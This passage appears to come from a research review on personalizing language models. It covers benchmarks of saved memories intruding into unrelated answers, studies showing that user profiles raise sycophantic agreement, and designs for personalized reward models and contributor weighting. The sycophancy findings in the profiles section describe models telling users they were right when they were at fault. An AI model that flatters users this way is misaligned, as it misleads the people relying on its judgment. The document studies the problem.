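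Finally, the model writes its answer with the saved line in its input. In one case from *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, a user asked what GDP measures. Claude Haiku 4.5 defined it correctly, then compared it to crime statistics because the profile described a retired police officer.

The earlier formula for a person's preference can represent this mistake with one more term:

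θ_is = μ + u_i + v_is

As before, μ is the group's average and u_i is how far person i's usual preference differs from it. The new term, v_is, is how far the person's preference in situation s differs from their own usual preference. No matter how many questions about leases she answers, we can learn only the sum of the three terms from her answers.

Suppose the developer knows that μ is 0, u_i and v_is each have a variance of 1, and the noise in a single answer has a variance of 4. After 400 answers about leases, the noise in the user's mean answer has a variance of 0.01. To predict her next choice about a lease, the developer should give that mean a weight of 2/2.01, or over 99%. To predict her choice about medicines, the weight should be only 1/2.01, or 50%. A system that leaves out v_is would use 1/1.01, or 99%, in both cases. If the 400 answers covered four kinds of request equally,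 the right weight for a fifth kind would rise to 79%. Some preferences, such as a wish for metric units, hardly vary between situations, so saving them as general traits does little harm.

### Knowing when to ignore a preference

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how often saved information gets into answers where it doesn't belong. They built 1,700 test items from the long conversation histories of 20 people. In one item, a user whose saved memories are mostly about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Other items check whether an assistant gives nearly identical answers to different questions about the same interest, or agrees with false claims. They tested six models with and without four memory systems, and adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%.

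Part of that drop was inevitable, because a model with no memories can't bring up the user's cooking and so is bound to do almost perfectly on unrelated questions. Comparing memory systems is more informative. With simple retrieval, GPT-4o-mini scored 78 out of 100 on unrelated questions and 49 on a separate test of remembering past conversations. With MEMOS, a more elaborate system, it scored 43 on unrelated questions and 78 on remembering. Better memory came with more intrusion in this case, though a third system, Mem0, did badly on both tests, scoring 48 and 6.

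Hu and colleagues also found that the models gave more than twice as much attention to each token of a memory as to each token of the user's question. Attention measures how much one part of the input affects what the model writes next. Extra steps that checked or condensed the memories raised the overall score by up to 20%, but the most helpful methods often made the models worse at remembering.

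People can usually tell when a preference doesn't matter. Feng and colleagues created RPEval, a benchmark that pairs requests with preferences and labels whether each preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it. People correctly identified 86% of the preferences to ignore. Four models from 2024 and 2025 identified between 6% and 38%, even though the prompt included an instruction to check whether the preference applied. The models were much better at using preferences than at ignoring them. GPT-4.1, for example, was right 96% of the time when the preference should dominate. When a request came with several preferences, people judged all of them correctly 73% of the time, compared with 2% to 6% for the models.

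The researchers conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences that don't apply, but their evidence is mixed. GPT-5 identified only 12% of the preferences it should have ignored, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, yet the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst.

One remedy is to have the model consider how the user would have worded the request if they had wanted the preference applied. For example, someone who wanted fast music at bedtime would probably have said so. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, this method handled every preference correctly in 73% of cases, compared with 48% for an ordinary prompt.

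### The same request in a different situation

In RPEval, the preferences a model should ignore are different from the ones it should use, so a model might fail because it misjudges particular subjects. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) removes that possibility by keeping the preference and the request the same and changing only the situation. In each of its 1,227 pairs of situations, the preference should guide the answer in one situation but not the other.

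In one pair of situations, a user at a market stall asks what to order, and the assistant has a saved note that they drink only pour-over coffee made from single-origin beans. The user has plenty of credit in one situation and only enough for the self-serve urn in the other. Claude Opus 5 picked a suitable reply in both situations when it had four to choose from, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user with little credit to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

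The eight models tested, all from 2026, chose suitable replies for both situations in 24% to 66% of pairs but wrote suitable answers for both in only 3.6% to 18.3%. In 71% to 92% of pairs, the written answers used the preference in both situations, and this range was almost the same for pairs where the model had chosen both replies correctly.

Changing the situation had little effect on how much the models relied on the preference. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-6 Astra's average reliance was 78 when the preference fitted the situation and 67 when it didn't. Without the saved preference, both figures were 11. Filtering memories by relevance would not solve this, because both situations are about coffee. One such filter judged the preference relevant to both situations in 98.6% of pairs.

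Prompts do more to prevent obvious intrusions than subtler ones. A stricter prompt raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate at writing both answers from 17.9% to 26.8%. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, researchers asked models to first consider whether they needed the personal information. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant references from 16 to 91 out of 100. But when users asked for advice, the share of useful options it mentioned rose only from 31% to 39%. It mentioned 83% when it had no personal information.

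PairPref may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Lu and colleagues excluded answers that offered one option for each possibility, although a user might welcome such an answer when the assistant is unsure. The benchmark also fixes in advance what each situation calls for. Someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might prefer to wait for it, but the users are invented, so nobody can ask them.

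### Profiles and agreement

A saved preference can also lead an assistant to take the user's side in a dispute. If the assistant has saved that she values directness, it might tell her that a rude email to a colleague was fine.

Jain and colleagues tested for this kind of agreement using two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students at American colleges, who sent an average of 90 requests each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas that ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?". The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be at fault. GPT-4o classed an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the poster had done anything wrong. The table shows how the rate of sycophantic answers changed when a model had a student's profile or full conversations in its input.

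| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with a profile | Change with full conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change | +25 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

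Facts about the students may not have caused these increases. Artificial conversations that had nothing to do with the student also raised the rate, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. In the two models the researchers checked, a better understanding of the student's personality made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that the instruction to personalize, which accompanied the profile, may have mattered more than information about the student.

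The pattern was different for political explanations, which moved closer to a student's views only when the model could infer those views from the student's conversations in its input.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared giving a model the user's own profile with giving it someone else's. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, and designed each message to get a model to agree when it shouldn't. Placing the matching profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

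Another user's profile made little difference, even though it had the same format as the user's own, which is good evidence that a profile's content matters. But personal conversations raised inappropriate agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when they belonged to a different user, while a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding lowered it by 1.45 points.

Some of the tendency to agree could come from training on people's votes, as OpenAI suspects happened with the GPT-4o update it withdrew. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for signs of this in three sets of human comparisons. They calculated how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was +23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Across all claims, it was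 +8.6 and +1.5 points, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate.

Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment differed in their participants, instructions and answers, so the gap on moral claims doesn't show that Chatbot Arena's visitors like flattery more. Those visitors voted on answers to their own questions, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries for a study of values. In Community Alignment, the two answers were equally agreeable in 70% of pairs, compared with 52% in Chatbot Arena, so annotators had fewer chances to reward agreement.

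### Whether the failure is personalization at all

If almost any user profile makes a model agree with the user, the failure has little to do with who the user is. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* took 1,000 questions that had already drawn sycophantic answers and repeated each with 20 profiles containing personal information. At least three-quarters of the profiles led to sycophancy for 57.8% of the questions, while a quarter or fewer did for only 5.5%.

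These percentages probably understate how often a particular profile matters, because a question that produces sycophancy with 18 of 20 profiles is more likely to enter such a sample than one that produces it with two.

In another test, the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, so that a user who had favoured option A now favoured option B, and 94.8% of the answers switched sides. The two results are compatible because a model can have a general tendency to side with the user and use the profile to work out which side that is. This might also explain why a mismatched profile had so little effect on average in the study of 14 models, since a stranger's profile often doesn't indicate the user's position. Deleting one preference would then stop the model from siding with the user on that subject but leave the general tendency in place.

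Personalization also had less effect than repeated use in an experiment with real people. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had no personal information for one group, summaries of earlier sessions for another, and a summary of a questionnaire about the participant for the third. All three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and rate it as more competent and useful, with no significant difference between them. The personalized groups noticed the personalization, but they didn't find the answers more or less appropriate than the control group did.

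After the first session, people in both personalized groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people in the control group. The chatbot that used summaries of earlier sessions had none yet, so it differed from the control only in its instructions. This fits the suggestion from the student study that an instruction to personalize can have an effect even without information about the user.

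The experiment doesn't rule out the failures seen in the benchmarks. It didn't measure sycophancy. All the conversations were about relationships, so the chatbots had few chances to apply a preference to an unrelated subject. Participants also might not have noticed if an answer left out something useful.

### Situations and people

Most of the benchmarks' test cases involve only the user whose preference the assistant has saved, and the mistake is about when that preference applies, so these cases don't show that models mistake a user's quirks for human values. An assistant that suggests fast music at bedtime to one user may correctly predict that most people would want something slower, and may suggest slow music to everyone else. The sycophancy tests don't show it either, because a model can tell a user that he was right without predicting that other people would agree.

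Some of PairPref's situations come closer to this mistake because they change who is present or who will benefit from the answer. Suppose a user who loves spicy food asks what to cook for a guest, and the assistant suggests a very hot curry. The answer doesn't show whether the assistant predicted that the guest would share her taste or applied her profile without taking the guest into account. PairPref's overall scores combine such cases with changes in time, money and health, so they don't show how often either explanation is correct.

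One could test this directly by asking the model what share of people like very spicy food, once with her profile in the input and once without it. If the model's prior knowledge carries as much weight as 23 people's answers, her preference should raise the estimate by no more than about 4 percentage points. A much larger rise would mean the model had mistaken her taste for a common one. If the estimate barely moved but the model still suggested the curry, the problem would be how it used the profile.

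The two faults need different remedies. If the assistant recorded that she wanted no caveats in a lease summary, or asked her whether the preference applied elsewhere, it could answer her question about medicines better, but it would still have no evidence about whether her tenants want caveats.

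## Reward models that separate shared from personal preferences

A developer with many users can build a reward model with two parts, one shared by everyone and one specific to each user. The developer can then use other people's choices to learn what the blunt user's tenants want, and still serve her. This applies the earlier split between a group's average and a person's departure from it, using a neural network. Researchers usually judge such models by how well they predict each person's choices. This tests the personal part fairly but gives weaker evidence about the shared part, which determines what a new user gets.

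### An example with two features

Suppose the reward model describes every answer by two numbers, one for accuracy and one for bluntness. Answer X is careful and scores (0.9, 0.1). Answer Y is blunt but gets some details wrong, and scores (0.6, 0.9). The model calculates how much a person likes an answer by multiplying each number by that person's weight for the feature and adding the results.

The blunt user's weights are (2, 1.5), so she prefers Y:

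X: 2 × 0.9 + 1.5 × 0.1 = 1.95
Y: 2 × 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.9 = 2.55

The average weights across all users are (2, 0), which give X a score of 1.8 and Y a score of 1.2. Her own weights favour Y by the same margin, 0.6. By the Bradley-Terry formula, she picks Y 65% of the time, while a person with average weights picks X 65% of the time.

The model can store her weights as the average, (2, 0), plus a personal departure of (0, 1.5). She then gets Y, and a new user gets X. If the developer makes her weights the default instead, new users get Y too, and the model predicts a 65% chance that a new user will prefer it. The correct figure for someone with average weights is 35%. New users also get a less accurate answer because her liking for bluntness outweighed the difference in accuracy, even though she cares about accuracy exactly as much as they do.

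The default can go wrong even if it only partly reflects her preferences. Y is 0.8 higher on bluntness and 0.3 lower on accuracy. With a weight of 2 on accuracy, Y wins whenever the weight on bluntness exceeds 2 × 0.3/0.8 = 0.75, which is half the weight she gives it.

### How the main designs work

The simplest design is a separate reward model for each person. Each model takes a prompt and an answer as input, and the developer trains it with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on that person's comparisons alone. This keeps one person's quirks out of other people's models, but a new user must supply enough comparisons to train a model from scratch.

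Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, proposed training the shared and personal parts together. Each known user i has an embedding, a list of numbers that goes into the model along with the prompt:

e_i = e_0 + o_i

Here e_0 is common to everyone and o_i is the user's own offset. A new user gets e_0. In the version that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, training uses every comparison twice, once with the user's embedding and once without any information about the user:

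loss = −[α log P(chosen over rejected, given the user) + (1 − α) log P(chosen over rejected, no user given)]

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At α = 0, this is ordinary pooled training. At α = 1, the model isn't trained to give accurate scores when it has no information about the user.

The user-free term is still a pooled Bradley-Terry model, so someone who supplies many comparisons can dominate it. Suppose the blunt user supplies 400 of 500 comparisons between answers like X and Y, and people with average weights supply the other 100. Y then wins about 59% of the 500. Although the personal term correctly attributes her choices to her, the default for new users still favours Y.

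Variational preference learning (VPL), from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, doesn't need to have met the user before. A network called the encoder reads a few of a person's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over z, a short list of numbers that represents their taste. A second network scores answers given z. Training maximizes

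average of log P(choice, given z) − KL(distribution of z given the person's comparisons, prior)

The first term rewards correct predictions. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, so the second term penalizes the encoder when its distribution for a person is far from a prior that everyone shares, much like shrinkage. For a new user, the developer runs the encoder on a few of their comparisons, without further training. The only extra information the method needs is which comparisons came from the same person. Because the encoder's output includes its uncertainty, the system can also choose the questions whose answers would be most informative about a person.

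Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL can learn to ignore z when there are few comparisons per person and the scoring network is powerful. It then acts as a single reward model for everyone. To address this, they create an imaginary counterpart for each annotator who makes the opposite choices, and use the symmetry between the two to guide the encoder.

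Low-rank models generalize the example with X and Y. They give user u's score for answer y to prompt x as

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

where φ is a list of K features that a shared network computes and w_u is the user's list of K weights. The formula resembles the one recommender systems use, except that a network computes the features, so the model can score answers nobody has rated. The developer fits φ and all the weights together with the Bradley-Terry loss, scoring each comparison with the weights of the person who made it. For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the K weights need estimating. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, did this from ten responses per user, and in human evaluations the resulting answers beat GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

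The learned features need not correspond to qualities that people have names for. Doubling one feature and halving everyone's weight on it leaves every prediction unchanged, and so does mixing two features and adjusting the weights to match. Bluntness, for example, might therefore be spread over several features, each of which also measures something else.

The last design, meta-learning, trains a model to learn quickly from a new user. *One Adapts to Any* keeps the weighted sum of features but adds w_0, a common starting point for the weights. During training, the researchers put a tenth of each user's comparisons in one set and the rest in another. They start the user's weights at w_0, take one small step that improves the predictions on the first set, and measure the error on the second. Then they adjust w_0 and the shared features to reduce that error. A new user's weights also start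 at w_0 and take one or a few steps.

A single choice gives the model little information about a user's preferences. Suppose w_0 is (2, 0), the step size is 1, and the blunt user picks Y over X. After one such step, her weights are about (1.81, 0.52). The model correctly raises her weight on bluntness, but it also lowers her weight on accuracy, because her choice could mean either that she values bluntness more or that she values accuracy less. The model would need comparisons between equally accurate answers to distinguish these explanations.

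### What happened when researchers compared the designs

Dong and colleagues tested eight methods on three datasets. Four were an existing reward model without further training, a pooled model, a pooled model with the user's ID added to the prompt, and one model per person. The others were the joint loss, VPL, a method that retrieves three of the user's earlier comparisons and adds them to the prompt, and group preference optimization (GPO), which trains a small network to predict choices from examples of earlier ones.

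Two of the datasets are synthetic. In Personal-LLM, the eight "users" are eight existing reward models. In P-SOUPS, researchers defined opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, and combined them into users who disagree about almost everything. The third records real people's choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. Dong and colleagues used the five annotators who had made the most choices. The table shows the share of users' choices that three of the methods predicted correctly with the most training data.

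| Dataset | Pooled model | One model per person | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM (synthetic) | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| P-SOUPS (synthetic) | 49% | 80% | 86% |
| Reddit summaries (real) | 64% | 62% | 68% |

The joint loss did best on all three, beating one model per person by up to 6 points, which suggests that learning from other people helps even when tastes conflict. But it needed enough data. With 1,000 training examples from P-SOUPS, it was right 55% of the time, compared with 74% for one model per person. With 10,000, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 79%.

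Personalization mattered much less for the real annotators. Apart from retrieval, which was no better than guessing on any dataset, the methods scored between 59% and 68% on the summaries, and the existing reward model scored 65% without further training. Each of the five annotators agreed with the majority of the five on 81–87% of comparisons, so there was little for a personal part to learn. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority. Five annotators choosing at random would each match the majority 69% of the time.

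The joint loss only partly helped the user who differed most from the others. This simulated user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority on just 33% of comparisons. The pooled model correctly predicted 35% of the user's choices, the joint model 57% and a separate model 71%. VPL also scored 35%, and its accuracy matched the pooled model's to the nearest percentage point for all eight users. This would be expected if VPL had ignored the user variable in the way Kim and Kim describe.

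For new simulated users, GPO was by far the best of the methods tested. With 30 comparisons it reached 83%, close to the 85% reached by separate models trained on the full data. With the same number of comparisons, giving a new user the reward model of the most similar existing user was no better than using the pooled model. But these simulated users never contradict themselves, so 30 of their choices provide more information than 30 of a real person's.

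Dong and colleagues also report losses of up to 20% on safety and reasoning tests after fitting models to individuals, which they call a personalization tax. Their results show the losses but don't clearly show that personalization caused them. They started from a reward model that scored 92% on safety and 84% on reasoning. After training on P-SOUPS, the individual models averaged 82% and 77%, while the pooled model fell to 70% and 58%. The pooled model also lost more than the individual ones on Personal-LLM. Further training on these synthetic preferences is the likelier cause, whether or not the developer separates the users. On the Reddit summaries, the individual models lost nothing on average.

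### Results with real people up to 2026

Later work confirms that the gains on real preferences are small. *One Adapts to Any* used 1,287 PRISM participants and 40 Reddit annotators. On PRISM, the pooled model predicted 64.4% of choices, VPL 64.3%, a low-rank model 63.0% and meta-learning 64.9%. With 100 comparisons from each Reddit annotator in the training group, meta-learning raised accuracy from 67.8% to 68.8%. (A newer underlying model added up to another point, but the pooled model did not have that advantage.)

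So nearly everything these models could predict about a person came from preferences that people shared. This may be partly because the participants wanted similar things. On PRISM, half a dozen conversations may also be too few to reveal a stable difference, as the earlier analysis of the same participants suggested. In either case, the personal part of the model can add little to the predictions, and it probably won't learn the blunt user's taste from a handful of votes.

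Meta-learning was right only 38% of the time for the tenth of PRISM participants it predicted worst, which is below chance. The researchers take such results as a sign that models struggle with people whose preferences are unusual, but some of the low accuracy could be luck. If the model were right 65% of the time for everybody, and each person had ten test comparisons, its accuracy for the unluckiest tenth would still average about 37%. The training method gives extra weight to people it predicts badly, but accuracy for the worst tenth was almost the same without that weighting, at 37.5%.

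Predictions should also be less confident for a person with six noisy comparisons than for one with 400 consistent ones. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) add this to the low-rank model in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. They represent each user as a distribution that narrows as comparisons accumulate, and derive the user's weights from the distribution's distance to a set of shared taste profiles. When the weights are spread over features that rank two answers differently, the predicted probability that the user prefers either answer moves towards 50%.

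On synthetic users with very diverse tastes, this method predicted 95.3% of choices, compared with 90.4% for a pooled model. On PRISM the figures were 61.8% and 60.1%, and on Reddit summaries, with 150 comparisons per training user, they were 62.9% and 60.9%. Calibration improved more clearly on PRISM, where the typical gap between the predicted probability and how often the prediction came true fell from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7. This may do more than a two-point gain in accuracy to keep an assistant from reading too much into a quirk, because the assistant can ask before acting when its estimate is uncertain.

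Lee and colleagues also show that estimating a new user's weights from a few examples, without drawing on how tastes vary among other people, can work worse than assuming the user is average. On the same very diverse synthetic users, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues predicted 94.4% of choices for people in the training data but only 81.1% for new ones. The pooled model, which assumes new users are average, predicted 90.5% of their choices.

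*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) supplements a user's own preferences with those of similar users instead of everyone's. Its reward model is a language model that writes a description of the user and a weighted list of criteria, then scores answers against them. It does this several times and averages the scores, then adds the average score it gets using similar users' preferences. The method improved on earlier ones by an average of 2.31%, and the extra scoring added about 3%. For a user who likes blunt answers, the system would draw on other users who like them too, so it need not pull her scores towards those of people who like caveats. But the two averages count equally however much the system knows about her, whereas shrinkage would rely less on other people as her own record grew.

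Results on synthetic users are hard to compare, even when the dataset has the same name. On Personal-LLM, a pooled model was right 74% of the time in Dong and colleagues' tests, 90–95% in Lee and colleagues', and about half the time in a third set of tests. Both the underlying models and the simulated users differed between tests, and researchers can set how much simulated users disagree. A large gain from personalization on synthetic users may therefore reflect the chosen level of disagreement more than how much personalization would help real people.

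### Whether a model uses what the user chose

In the third set of tests, *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined reward models that receive a user's earlier comparisons as text in the prompt. The researchers swapped the labels, so that every answer the user had chosen appeared as rejected and every rejected answer appeared as chosen. The swapped labels describe a person with the opposite taste, yet 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same.

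The models did use the comparisons. On one dataset, a model's accuracy on its training data was 97% with them and 48% without. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on other clues, such as what the person had asked about, and made little use of which answer had won. Such a model might learn that people who ask about leases get blunt answers, without learning that this user likes blunt answers.

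Wang and colleagues' alternative, test-time training, stores the comparisons in a small set of weights for each user. Each comparison changes those weights to raise the scores of answers like the chosen one and lower the scores of answers like the rejected one. The update happens while the model processes the comparison, so there is no separate round of training for each user. They prove that, in a simplified model with one layer, swapping all the labels exactly reverses the effect on the score difference between any two answers. When the labels were swapped in practice, 78% of correct predictions changed.

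On a benchmark built from two opposed kinds of user, test-time training was right 75% of the time, compared with 70% for meta-learning and 53% for putting comparisons in the prompt. The models had only half a billion and one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and every user was constructed. A much larger model may follow labels in its prompt better. But a developer could easily test any of these designs by swapping the labels before trusting it to have learned someone's taste.

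*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular person. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, one per person, each with a list of what that person wanted from the answer. A language model wrote one answer that met those criteria and another that avoided them. Human raters scored how well the answers met the criteria, and the averages were about 4.9 out of 5 for the first kind and 1.5 for the second. No tested model scored above 76% in any subject area. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 72% and 76%, ahead of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

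However, the models received no information about the person in this test. They could only choose the answer that seemed better in general, so a score of 76% reflects how much one person's criteria overlap with common ones. In one case, someone with a problem at work wanted advice on talking to their supervisor, which most people would probably consider good advice. The answers that avoided the criteria also received slightly lower ratings for general quality, which would have helped the models a little. Gemini 3 Flash could apply the person's criteria when the researchers provided them, and was then right 98–99% of the time.

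Inferring the criteria from a person's history was harder. Putting the raw history in the prompt made standard reward models worse. When a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria, they returned to their earlier level and often exceeded it. Models trained with personalized designs, including VPL and GPO, scored between 49% and 68% without a profile. Adding one helped in 12 of 15 cases, but the highest score was only 71%. This is not a strong test of those designs, because most rely on repeated choices by the same person, and Ma and colleagues had to adapt them to a benchmark with one question per person.

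### Whether the shared part is a sound default

A model can predict every known user perfectly and still have a bad default. In the example with X and Y, the shared weights are (2, 0), the blunt user's departure is (0, 1.5), and a typical person's departure is (0, 0). If we add (0, 1.5) to the shared weights and subtract it from everyone's departure, the blunt user's departure becomes (0, 0) and the typical person's becomes (0, −1.5). Each person's total is unchanged, so the model makes the same predictions for all of them. But the shared weights are now (2, 1.5), so a new user gets Y.

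Accuracy on known users can't distinguish these two models, so something else in the training has to determine the default. In the joint loss, the user-free term determines it, and that term favours whoever supplied the most comparisons. Meta-learning chooses w_0 as a good starting point for learning, which may not be a good guess about someone who has not yet made any choices. Its extra weight on people who are hard to predict may also pull w_0 towards unusual tastes. With VPL, if a developer drew z at random from the prior, each new user would be given the taste of a randomly chosen kind of person.

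A direct test would be to have the model predict the choices of people outside the training data before it has seen any of their comparisons. The pooled model in *One Adapts to Any* was right 64.3% of the time for PRISM participants in its training data and 64.2% of the time for the others, so this default had not overfitted to the people whose comparisons trained it. But both groups came from the same pool of participants, so the comparison would miss any taste common to that pool, as in OpenAI's five-group test.

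The shared features have the same limitation, since they reflect who supplied the training data and which answers those people saw. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained the shared part of an assistant on a thousand people simulated by a language model, then adapted it to each real user on the user's own device. In a study, the 34 participants more often preferred the adapted assistant's responses. The approach avoids collecting anyone's private conversations. But its data on how preferences vary comes from a language model's role-play, which can imitate real variety poorly, as the earlier experiments with simulated survey respondents showed.

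A new user may also care about something the features don't capture. Suppose she mainly wants worked examples, and the model's only features are accuracy and bluntness. If two answers are equal on both and only one contains an example, the model gives them the same score whatever her weights are, and predicts a 50% chance that she will prefer the one with the example. If answers with examples also tend to be gentler, the model will give bluntness a negative weight for her and recommend gentle answers even when they contain no examples. More comparisons from her would make the model more confident in that weight unless the developer also retrained the features.

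## Other ways to limit one person's influence

A reward model with a personal part still needs a rule for how much each person's choices count towards the shared part. The developer can set that rule openly and also limit what the assistant does with the preferences it learns.

### Counting people instead of comparisons

Suppose 100 people supply 10,000 comparisons. The blunt user and 19 others make 400 each, and the remaining 80 people make 25 each, so 20% of the people supply 80% of the data. Ordinary training weights every comparison equally, so the blunt user gets 16 times as much weight as any of those 80 people.

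The effective number of people is a measure of how much this matters:

effective number = 1 / (sum of squared shares)

The 20 heavy contributors each supply 4% of the data, and the 80 occasional ones each supply 0.25%. The squares of these shares add up to 20 × 0.04² + 80 × 0.0025² = 0.0325, so the pool is worth 1/0.0325 ≈ 31 equal contributors, which was also the upper limit for Anthropic's 2022 pool. To make the pool worth 100 equal contributors again, the developer can divide each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons its contributor made.

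The drawback is more noise, because an average of 25 answers is less precise than an average of 400. The table shows the error variance in the estimated average taste, using the earlier formula with a noise variance σ² of 4.

| Rule | Tastes differ widely (τ² = 1) | Tastes hardly differ (τ² = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Every comparison counts equally | 0.0329 | 0.00073 |
| Every person counts equally | 0.0113 | 0.00140 |
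| Best possible weights | 0.0113 | 0.00068 |

Compared with counting every comparison equally, counting people equally cuts the error by about two-thirds when tastes differ widely but nearly doubles it when they hardly differ. The best weights are proportional to 1/(τ² + σ²/m), where m is the number of comparisons a person made. They give the blunt user 1.15 times an occasional contributor's weight in the first case and 8.5 times in the second. A developer who doesn't know how much tastes vary (τ²) should probably count people equally, since doing so adds less than 0.001 to the error in this example, while counting comparisons can add more than 0.02.

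A simpler method is to cap the number of comparisons the developer keeps from each person. With a cap of 25, the effective number is again 100 and the error variance is 0.0116 when tastes differ widely, but three-quarters of the data goes unused. A cap of 100 keeps 4,000 comparisons and gives an effective number of 64.

Neither rule helps on a subject where the blunt user is almost the only contributor. If she makes all the comparisons about leases, she has all the weight on leases under either rule. Both rules also require a record of who made each comparison. Someone with 50 accounts counts as 50 people, and a developer can prevent that only by finding out more about everyone's identity.

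### Privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for hiding what any one person contributed to a dataset, and it also limits how far that person can change the result. In the user-level version, if two datasets differ only in one person's answers, no outcome of training may be more than e^ε times as probable with one dataset as with the other, apart from a small allowance. A smaller ε puts a tighter limit on each person's influence.

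*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) applies this to reward models. At each step, its method calculates how each person's comparisons would change the model, then averages those changes for each person before averaging across people. It leaves out people whose changes are far from most others' and adds random noise to the rest. A cruder method flips some of the recorded choices at random, but with 50 comparisons per person and ε = 8, it could leave each choice unchanged only 54% of the time, making the resulting choices nearly random.

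The researchers tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 users and 50 comparisons from each. GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries with those the model wrote before preference training. At ε = 8, the trained model won 63% of the time. At ε = 3, it won 39%, so preference training with that much noise made the summaries worse. Even ε = 3 allows one person's answers to make an outcome 20 times as probable, and ε = 8 allows a factor of about 3,000. These are worst cases, and a typical person's effect should be far smaller.

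Leaving out unusual people protects the majority from one person's quirk, but it also ignores everyone else who shares that quirk. The method continues only if about 80% of pairs of people suggest similar changes, and it drops anyone whose changes resemble those of fewer than half the others. Real preferences seldom divide cleanly, but suppose the people who like bluntness all push the model in one direction and everyone else pushes it in another. If those who like bluntness make up less than about 11% of the people, they have no effect on training, and if they make up more, training stops.

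### Giving priority to the worst-off group

With equal weights, ordinary training still ranks answers roughly by how often they win comparisons. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists other rules a developer could choose, including consensus, a random choice among people's favourites and helping whoever is worst off, and points out that each reflects a different moral priority.

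*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains an assistant to help the worst-off group. It addresses the opposite of the blunt user's error, where a majority's taste overrides everyone else's. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best explains that person's choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Each round of training then finds the group whose reward model gives the assistant's current answers the lowest average score, and adjusts the assistant to raise that score.

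They tested this on users simulated by GPT-4, in pairs of groups with opposed preferences. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 70% of one group's choices. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, the model predicted only 42% of them. An assistant trained on the ten-to-one data beat the original model in only 45% or 46% of comparisons judged by the smaller group's preferences. With MaxMin, the assistant won between 56% and 60%.

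Much of that improvement may have come from balancing the data. The researchers describe MaxMin's training data as evenly divided between the groups, and a single reward model trained on balanced data reached 52% to 54%. That model is the fairer comparison, and MaxMin beats it by 2 to 8 percentage points for that group. With only 50 test prompts and GPT-4 as the judge, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

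MaxMin can also give a very small group a lot of power. Suppose 99 users value a softened answer at 1 and a blunt one at 0, and one user values them the other way round. An assistant that maximizes the average never gives a blunt answer. If MaxMin treats the one user as a separate group, the assistant does best by the worst-off group when half its answers are blunt, so one person in 100 would determine half of what everyone sees. With only two groups, the method would instead put her in whichever fitted her better, so the developer partly decides who has this power by choosing how many groups to allow.

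Deciding who is worst off is also difficult, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores within each group. If one group's scores all happened to be ten points higher, that group would look much better off, and MaxMin would stop helping it. The developer has to set a common scale some other way, and people's choices can't show whether that scale is fair.

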